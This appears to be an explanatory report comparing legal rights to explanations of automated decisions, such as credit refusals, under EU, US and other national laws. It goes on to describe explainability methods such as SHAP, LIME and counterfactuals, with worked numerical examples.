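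The last sentence of that letter is a counterfactual explanation. According to the press release, the Court said that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents this as part of what companies must explain, but the Court only approved it as one method, so a company can probably comply in another way. A counterfactual alone may fall short, because applicants can learn from it what to change without learning which data the company used.

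The judgment is harder to comply with when the model is a black box. A company that uses a scorecard can give the actual arithmetic in its letter, but one that uses a neural network would probably rely on a post-hoc explanation. If that explanation does not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, the company has not described the procedure it "actually applied".

### Who gets to see a trade secret?

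Dun & Bradstreet argued that its scoring logic, including what information it used and how, was a trade secret. Credit agencies have a real interest in secrecy, because a competitor could copy a model whose weights were public and some borrowers might learn to manipulate their scores.

The Court accepted that data protection is not an absolute right, but it didn't let the company judge its own trade secret claim. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The person should not be refused all information. The Court also held that national law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

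This is a sensible compromise because someone outside the company can now check whether the secret is genuine, but it is slow for the applicant. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls it a first step and notes that consumers still can't get the protected information directly. Few people will go through a regulator or a court over a €10 phone contract, so companies may still benefit from claiming secrecy.

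### How the two rights fit together

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | An individual whose personal data the controller uses | Any affected person, possibly including companies |
| Who must answer | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| Human involvement | The right is lost if a human really decides | The right remains |
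| Use of personal data | Required | Not required |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Deadline | One month, which the controller can extend by two | None stated |
| Next step | Contest the decision, or complain to the data protection authority | Complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 |

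Article 86 only fills gaps, so a person with a full right to explanation under the GDPR can't also use Article 86. Other laws reduce its scope further. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their data, even if a human took part. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Article 86 may therefore add very little for ordinary consumer loans. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) points to a similar right for platform workers, such as delivery riders, in Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive.

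Article 86 should matter more in hiring and public benefits, where an official or a manager often makes the final decision. AlgoSoc also mentions systems that optimise work schedules or school services using non-personal data, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

BEUC thinks the Dun & Bradstreet standard also applies to Article 86. Both provisions use "meaningful", and the Court derived the content of the GDPR right from its purpose, a method that works equally well for the AI Act. But the Court relied on the right to contest a decision in Article 22 of the GDPR, and Article 86 has no such right attached. Article 86 also refers to the system's role in the procedure, not to the logic involved. BEUC's best answer is Recital 171 of the AI Act, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A person can't decide whether to bring a discrimination claim, for instance,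 without knowing which factors counted against them. The Court will probably require something close to the GDPR standard, perhaps with less detail about the model's calculations.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and most of the Act's remaining rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86's start date can therefore be read in two ways.

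A rejected applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies, because the EU's lawmakers named the sections they wanted to delay and did not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and unfinished national arrangements as reasons for the delay, but a bank can tell someone why it refused a loan without either. Annex III also plainly lists credit scoring.

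The bank could reply that Article 86 covers only decisions involving a "high-risk AI system", and that no system legally counts as one yet. A system on the list becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. So the right may formally apply but cover no decisions until 2 December 2027.

The bank's reading is probably correct. If being on the list were enough, the term "high-risk" in Article 86 would be redundant. Deployers would also owe explanations today for systems that Article 6(3) will exempt in 2027, which makes little sense. But no court has settled the question. A cautious bank could answer the requests it receives, since the GDPR or consumer credit law will often require an explanation anyway.

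Many people may still have no right to an explanation after December 2027. Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems, and its wording covers the whole Regulation, not just Chapter III. If courts read this wording literally, someone rejected in 2029 by an employer using an unchanged 2026 hiring tool would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

### No fine on the Act's main list

A deployer that ignores a request under Article 86 faces weaker penalties than one that breaches its other duties. Article 99(4), as adopted in 2024, lists the breaches that can lead to the Act's main fines for providers and deployers. For deployers, it includes breaches of Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50, but not Article 86. Article 26 requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so the bank could receive such a fine for failing to tell them, but not for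 refusing to explain its decision.

Member states can fill this gap, because Article 99(1) requires them to set penalties for infringements of the Act. These penalties could differ from country to country. Under the GDPR, violating a person's right of access can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A compliance department with limited time would therefore have good reason to handle GDPR requests first.

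People can also complain to an authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, and consumer organisations can now enforce the Act through collective actions.

### Two early cases from Bulgaria

The Sofia District Court has already sent the Court of Justice two sets of questions about Article 86, but neither case looks likely to produce a useful ruling on it.

In *Yettel* (C-806/24), a mobile operator sued a customer over unpaid bills. The Official Journal of the EU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions that the Sofia court submitted in November 2024, five of which refer to Article 86. The court wants to know whether consumers may learn which algorithm and parameters generated their invoices, and whether a judge can demand the source code. Another question is whether a customer can have to pay part of the legal costs if the operator explained its calculations only after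 suing. Article 86 seems the wrong basis for requiring such explanations, because Annex III doesn't list billing and a program that multiplies a tariff by the remaining months of a contract may not be AI.

*DZI* (C-245/25) is a dispute between two insurers. A court expert wrote a report using software that may include AI, then checked the calculations against his own professional knowledge. The Sofia court asks whether this makes the software high-risk, and whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm. According to EU Law Radar, courts could hardly use proprietary software if experts had to give a full account, because its makers won't reveal how it works. It adds that without this requirement, the parties will learn only as much as the software licence allows.

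The last two questions in *DZI* are whether a national court can seek an interpretation of rules that don't yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. An answer could help settle when Article 86 starts to apply. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that both cases were still before the Court and that neither could succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet".

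### Would the explanation help?

AlgoSoc doubted the practical value of Article 86 even before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthened the GDPR right and increased its overlap with Article 86. AlgoSoc suggests that people might sometimes do better to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions. That seems optimistic for someone without a lawyer. AlgoSoc also says that Article 86 at least lets people go to the decision-maker without starting legal proceedings.

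A model's reasons may also mean little to the person affected. Dirutigliano and Baldini use a well-known distinction between three causes of opacity: companies keep a system secret, the public lacks the technical skill to understand it, or the system is too complex for anyone to follow. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addresses secrecy through review by a court or authority and lack of skill by requiring plain language, but it offers no remedy for complexity.

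Another problem is that models find correlations, not causes. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that dog owners tend to be less creditworthy. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that owning a dog had lowered their score, and the applicant would still not understand why it should matter. However, the applicant could use the explanation to challenge the bank for considering dogs at all. Dirutigliano and Baldini still want the right to an explanation to be a pillar of AI regulation, as long as people receive explanations they can understand and act on.

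BEUC worries that people won't ask for an explanation. It wants guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants any company that believes it owes no explanation to have to give its reasons within a short, fixed period. These proposals would help people who don't know their rights, but they would require lenders to write explanations for many applicants who don't want them. The extra cost should be small for a lender that already generates its refusal letters automatically.

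### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The right people can use today may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in hiring and credit. Some business groups welcome the change as a clarification. For example, an online lender that promises an answer within a minute can't keep that promise with human officers, so it wants to be sure its service is legal.

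National governments in the Council have partly reversed the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (draft, June 2026) again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such automated decisions, but its recital keeps the looser test of necessity.

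The proposal leaves Article 15(1)(h) in place, and if companies automate more decisions, the GDPR right to an explanation will cover more of them. The greater threat to explanations is a change to access requests. EDRi says the Commission's version would let companies refuse or charge for requests that are not exclusively about data protection. A worker who wants an explanation to fight a dismissal could therefore be refused or charged. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, is narrower, focusing on cases where the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as a person offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

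The Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The definition matters because the GDPR right to an explanation applies only when the data count as personal. Parliament has yet to decide. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council will start negotiating the final text.

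## What do laws outside the EU require?

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were refused. Newer laws in Colorado, California, South Korea, Quebec, China and the UK also cover decisions such as hiring, but some accept a general description of the system or don't require an explanation when one isn't technically feasible.

Laws also differ in what a company must produce. Some require reasons for an individual decision, so a bank must tell a rejected applicant that, for example, late payments led to the rejection. Others require a description of the tool's purpose, inputs and general logic, and the bank can send everyone the same text. Still others require companies to publish test results covering many people. New York City's hiring law, for example, makes employers publish a summary of a bias audit of certain hiring tools. If an audit finds that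 a tool selects 40% of the men and 25% of the women who apply, a regulator has grounds to investigate, but a woman the tool rejected still won't know what counted against her.

### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a US anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. As Judge Tate summarised the duty in *Jochum v. Pico Credit*, a creditor that takes "adverse action" on an application must notify the applicant and give a written statement of the specific reasons. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. American applicants therefore don't have to argue about how much a human took part, an issue that can decide a case under the GDPR.

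The creditor normally has 30 days to send the notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice can either give the reasons or tell applicants that they have the right to request them. The duty can arise before anyone fills in a form. Under Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, a lender has denied credit if it tells someone that it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record.

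US lenders must give specific reasons for rejecting an application, but they don't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that wrote only "You scored 57 and we require 75" would therefore break US law, while a bank could at least try to defend that explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. But the US lender "need not describe how or why a factor" hurt the application, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

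The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't fix a number, although the CFPB discourages giving more than four. If the lender uses a scoring system, the commentary allows it to name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

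Here is how this could work for the applicant who scored 57, with invented averages for a lender whose customers mostly have poor credit histories:

| | Income | Credit history | Current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 45 | 0 | 12 |
| Average for people who just passed | 38 | 22 | 16 |
| Applicant's gap | +7 | −22 | −4 |
| Average for all applicants | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| Applicant's gap | +11 | −3 | −6 |

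The applicant's main problem is credit history when compared with people who just passed, but time in the current job when compared with all applicants. Yet full marks for time in the job would have raised the total only to 65, which is still a refusal. The lender would probably list both factors in either case, but it has some freedom over which to put first, even with a model anyone can read. A neural network doesn't give each factor a fixed number of points to subtract, so the lender first needs a post-hoc explanation to estimate what each factor contributed.

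Lenders must also disclose the actual reasons, even when applicants can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. If a lender's model lowered an applicant's score for owning a dog, the lender would have to disclose that if it was a principal reason. But ECOA doesn't entitle applicants to learn what change would have led to approval, or to have a human reconsider the decision.

ECOA's notice rules bind only creditors, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024). The notices it requires must identify the agency that supplied the report, so that people can check their file for errors.

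### What survives of the federal guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that creditors must still give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, one of nearly 70 guidance documents it revoked that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

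The withdrawal left the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary in place, and none of them contains an exception for complex models. The circular had only interpreted the existing duty to give specific reasons. A lender can now argue that its model is too complex to explain without having to overcome the circular, but the argument looks weak because the statute still requires specific reasons.

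Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. Morgan Lewis also reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Refused applicants can still sue for damages, as the couple in *Jochum* did, though someone who receives a vague letter may not realise it is unlawful.

### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

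Colorado's new law covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. If the outcome is bad for the consumer, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what role the system played, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Consumers can also have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review. The developer must give the deployer documentation on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

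A company could describe the system's role without giving any reasons for the decision. The attorney general's draft rules would close that gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in its August version, requires the principal reasons and, like Regulation B, rejects "internal standards" as an answer. It also goes further than Regulation B. If a landlord doubled a deposit because of a risk score, the tenant would have to be told the score, say 82 out of 100, and the personal data behind it. A company that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply. The draft proposes much the same rule as the circular the CFPB withdrew fifteen months earlier, but applies it to far more than credit.

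Companies may still withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they are doing so. Under the draft, a creditor that sends a proper ECOA notice about a loan doesn't have to give its reasons again, but it must also explain how to get information about the system and how to use the Colorado rights. If the creditor sends a debt to collections, it must give the full Colorado explanation because it gives no ECOA notice for that decision.

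The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the revised draft goes beyond the statute. Under the draft, a system is presumed to have influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful officer and an accurate model will often agree. That is a fair point, but companies can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption like this, a company could have staff approve every output and claim that the system influenced nothing.

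Crenshaw also opposes naming every data source and disclosing scores, which competitors or fraudsters might use to work out a model's logic. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, to adopt the final rules. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins.

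### California's narrower trigger

California finalized its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households, while Colorado has no minimum size.

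*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that employs such a reviewer can therefore escape the rules, which gives businesses a small incentive to choose tools whose outputs their staff can interpret.

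If the rules apply, the business must describe the system before using it. Consumers can later ask how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions.

California's rules list lending as a significant decision, but they may do little for a refused borrower because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California exempts.

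### South Korea's limit of technical feasibility

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts most of its duties on "high-impact" AI, a simpler scheme than the EU's risk levels (Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, 2025). High-impact uses include hiring, loan screening and student assessment (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, English translation by CSET). Companies must work out for themselves whether their AI qualifies, though they can ask the science ministry to decide.

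A company that offers high-impact AI, or a service based on it, must make and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. This duty applies only "within technically feasible limits", as Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* words it. The duty doesn't specify who must receive the explanation, but under the Act's general principles, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful one, again where feasible.

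There is a good case for the limit, because some models can't be explained accurately with current methods, and a company under an absolute duty to explain them might invent a plausible story. But a developer can also choose an opaque model and then cite its opacity as the reason for saying little. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking whether the company could have used a more interpretable model for the same job. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that a government agency published guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, but the Act as passed capped fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a large bank.

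### Quebec, China and the UK

Quebec law gives people one of the clearest rights to an explanation of automated decisions. Since September 2023, businesses have had to tell people when a decision about them is made exclusively by automated processing. On request, a business must disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. The person can also put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The decision need not be important, so a refused phone contract would count. The weakness is that these duties apply only to exclusively automated decisions, so a business can avoid them by giving a human a real part in the decision.

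China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law doesn't specify what the explanation must contain. Separate rules from March 2022 require online services to publish the basic principles and main mechanisms of their recommendation algorithms.

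The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, then loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. When such a decision is made without meaningful human involvement, they must still tell the person about it and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. People also still have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions, but British courts need not follow the EU judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though they can consider it, because it came after Brexit.

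| Law | Who explains to whom | Trigger | What they must explain | Main limit or excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Creditor to applicant | Credit refusal or other adverse action, with or without AI | Specific principal reasons | Needn't say how or why a factor counted |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Deployer to consumer | Bad outcome that a system materially influenced | The system's role; principal reasons under the draft rules | Trade secrets |
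| California, from January 2027 | Business to consumer | Significant decision without human involvement | The system's logic, its output and how the business used it | Business size; exempt data |
| South Korea | AI company; recipient not named | High-impact use | Results, main criteria, outline of training data | Technical feasibility |
| Quebec | Business to the person, on request | Exclusively automated decision | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Real human part in the decision |
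| China | Company to the person, on request | Automated decision with major influence | An explanation, with no set content | Vague standard |
| UK | Controller to the person | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; its logic on request | Meaningful human involvement |

### One refusal under three laws

Suppose the applicant with 57 points was refused because of two missed payments that really belonged to someone with the same name.

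Under US federal law, an applicant who is denied credit can demand the principal reasons. The lender's letter might list "late payments on past loans" and "time in current job." Those reasons are enough to make the applicant suspect a mistake, and if the record came from a credit agency, a separate notice tells them where to dispute it. The lender doesn't have to disclose that credit history earned 0 points out of 30 or that 18 more points would have led to approval.

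From January 2027, the applicant in Colorado could also ask for the system's name, its developer and the sources of its data. They could have the record corrected and get a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Under the October draft, an access request would also reveal the score of 57.

In South Korea, the AI Basic Act gives the applicant a less certain claim. If the bank counts as a company offering a high-impact service, its plan must cover results and main criteria. The bank might reply that its model considers income, credit history and employment. The applicant could argue that explaining a result means saying which of these counted against them. The bank couldn't plausibly call that infeasible, because a scorecard's arithmetic is easy to show.

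If an American bank replaced its scorecard with a neural network it couldn't explain, it would still have to give the applicant specific reasons, in Colorado as in other states. A Korean bank that made the same change could argue that it now had to explain less to the applicant.

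## How do the main explanation methods work, and which legal duties can they serve?

A bank that replaces its scorecard with a neural network needs a way to find the reasons for each refusal, and several methods can help. SHAP and LIME assign each of the applicant's characteristics a number for its influence on the score. A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to approval, and an effect plot shows how predictions vary across all of the bank's customers.

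To compare the explanation methods, suppose a loan applicant has a low income, a short credit history and one missed payment. The bank's neural network predicts a 60% chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 40%.

### Models people can read directly

The simplest way to get reasons for a decision is to use a model whose arithmetic people can follow. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for a linear model, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight. The bank compares the refused applicant with an approved one and multiplies the difference in each characteristic by its weight. If every €1,000 of income is worth 2 points and the refused applicant earns €9,000 less, income explains 18 points of the gap between their scores.

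The same subtraction works for an additive model, which has a curve for each characteristic instead of a fixed weight. An extra €1,000 of income can then change the model's output more for someone earning €15,000 than for someone earning €90,000.

Linear models, additive models and ordinary scorecards all assume that the effect of one characteristic doesn't depend on the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains how developers calculate a scorecard's points. They sort each characteristic into categories, measure how common each category is among defaulters compared with other borrowers, and multiply the result by a weight from a regression. Someone using 85% of their credit limit therefore gets the same points for it whether they have a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. A lender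 may reasonably think these two people are not equally risky.

A small decision tree can treat them differently, but it becomes hard to read as it gains branches. Linear models can also become unreadable. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds of characteristics contribute to it, even if every weight is visible.

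Neural networks let characteristics interact, which is one reason they can predict better, but interactions make it harder to determine how much each characteristic contributed to a prediction. In the example, a missed payment raises the predicted risk from 20% to 30% for someone with an ordinary income, and from 30% to 50% for someone with a low income. So there is no single obvious way to measure how much the missed payment contributed to the applicant's predicted risk.

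### SHAP divides up the score

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, now one of the most widely used feature attribution methods. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In a credit model, the players are the applicant's characteristics, and SHAP assigns each one a share of the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average for a comparison group.

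SHAP needs the model, the applicant's record and the comparison group. Suppose everyone in the group has a ten-year credit history and no missed payments, and only their incomes vary. Their average predicted risk is 0.20, or 20%. A developer gives everyone in the group the applicant's low income, runs the model again and gets an average of 0.30. Repeating this for every combination of characteristics produces eight averages:

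| Characteristics taken from the applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Low income | 0.30 |
| Short history | 0.25 |
| Missed payment | 0.30 |
| Low income and short history | 0.35 |
| Low income and missed payment | 0.50 |
| Short history and missed payment | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.60 |

Low income adds 0.10 if the developer puts it in first, but 0.20 if the short history and missed payment are already there. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every possible order. The Shapley formula for the share φ of characteristic i is:

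φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of characteristics, and S is a set of characteristics that doesn't include i. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of characteristics in S, and v(S) is the average risk in the table when those characteristics come from the applicant. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. By convention, 0! is 1.

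With three characteristics there are six orders. Income comes first in two of them and last in two, so each of those cases gets a weight of 1/3. It comes second after history in one order and second after the missed payment in another, so these cases get 1/6 each:

Income = 1/3 × (0.30 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.35 − 0.25) + 1/6 × (0.50 − 0.30) + 1/3 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.15

The same calculation gives 0.075 for the short history and 0.175 for the missed payment. The three shares add up to 0.40, the gap between the group's average of 0.20 and the applicant's 0.60. A refusal letter that listed the reasons from largest share to smallest would start with the missed payment.

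Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the score meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing characteristic gets a share of zero, and a characteristic's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the characteristic matters more or has the same effect. This is a good argument for the formula, but it doesn't determine which comparison group the bank should use.

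The number of combinations doubles with each added characteristic. Three characteristics require 8 averages and 20 require more than a million, so developers usually use estimates. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a weighted regression to a sample of the combinations. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model.

The calculation also usually assumes that characteristics are independent. Combining one person's card balance of €9,000 with another's credit limit of €5,000 can create a borrower who couldn't exist, for whom the model's prediction may mean very little. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this particular problem by always replacing the balance, the limit and the share of the limit in use together.

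SHAP values are also easy to misread as predictions of what would happen if a characteristic changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old patient. The doctor might conclude that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. That would be correct in an additive model, but in a model with interactions, changing the age can also change the SHAP values of the other characteristics, and the predicted risk may even fall.

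### A different comparison group can give a different reason

Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with people who earn more. Their credit histories and payment records are the same as in the original group, but their average predicted risk is only 0.10.

The four averages that include the applicant's own income stay the same, because they don't use the group's incomes. The other four each fall by 0.10, to 0.10 with none of the applicant's values, 0.15 with the short history, 0.20 with the missed payment and 0.30 with both.

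| | Compared with ordinary earners | Compared with high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of low income | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Share of short history | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Share of missed payment | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Total gap | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When the applicant is compared with high earners instead of ordinary earners, the main reason changes from the missed payment to low income, although the applicant, the model and the decision are the same. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, because the main reason in each is the factor that most separates the applicant from the comparison group.

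Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in simulated credit data. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen at random or because the model's decision trees treated them most like the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors. The errors might have mattered more with a less accurate model.

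One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. People in the randomly chosen comparison group also used 53% on average, but only about half had ever paid late, so late payment was the leading reason. People in the similar group had all paid late but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

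There is no neutral choice of comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that comparing someone with the average prediction may mean comparing them with a result that no real person would get. Nair and colleagues say that banks commonly compare refused applicants with someone who has the best or nearly the best value on every feature, but they think a typical value, such as the median, is more reasonable. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison group to fit the question. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them but approved similar people needs a comparison with those people.

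Regulation B gives American lenders some freedom to choose the group they compare a refused applicant with. A bank should at least choose that group in advance and use it consistently. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison gave the least embarrassing reason for each refusal.

### LIME draws a straight line near one case

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a black-box model with a simple model that only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one being explained. It needs the black-box model, the applicant's record and a measure of how similar two records are.

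The software creates thousands of altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the black box on each one. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original record and the developer chooses σ. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and a copy at distance 2 has 0.02. The output is a short list of characteristics with positive or negative coefficients, and the developer sets its maximum length.

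LIME can help developers discover that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the program.

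LIME assumes that the black-box model is almost linear near the case being explained. The nearest approval may be too far from a refused applicant's case for this to hold, which is why Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for explaining many refusals. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income at first lowers the applicant's predicted risk by one percentage point. At that rate, the applicant would need €20,000 more to lower the risk from 60% to 40%. But if the effect gets stronger at higher incomes, €12,000 might be enough.

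LIME's weights also don't necessarily add up to the applicant's score, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so a bank can't rely on them to account for the whole score.

### Counterfactuals search for a different outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the applicant's record that would reverse the decision. This doesn't require describing the model's inner workings. To search for a counterfactual with software, a developer needs the model, the applicant's record, the pass mark and a way to measure the size of a change.

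The SHAP table above already contains two results for the refused applicant, because everyone in that comparison group had a ten-year history and no missed payments. Without the missed payment, the predicted risk would have been 35%, and the bank would have approved the loan. With a ten-year history but the same missed payment, it would have been 50%, still a refusal. Suppose the developer also tries higher incomes and finds that the risk falls to 40% when income rises from €24,000 to €36,000. The bank could then write:

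"We would have approved your loan if you had not missed a payment. We would also have approved it despite the missed payment if your income had been €36,000."

Switching the comparison to high earners would not change this letter, because a counterfactual depends only on the applicant, the model and the pass mark. Running the model once on the changed record is enough to check the counterfactual. But the bank has to decide which changes count as small. There is no natural way to say whether €12,000 more income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals.

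Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. The choice of counterfactual affects which of these a person can do. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and either a higher income or a record without a missed payment would have led to approval. If the missed payment was really someone else's, an explanation that mentioned it would show the applicant that correcting the record should reverse the refusal. If the bank mentioned only income, the applicant might spend years trying to earn more and never discover the mistake.

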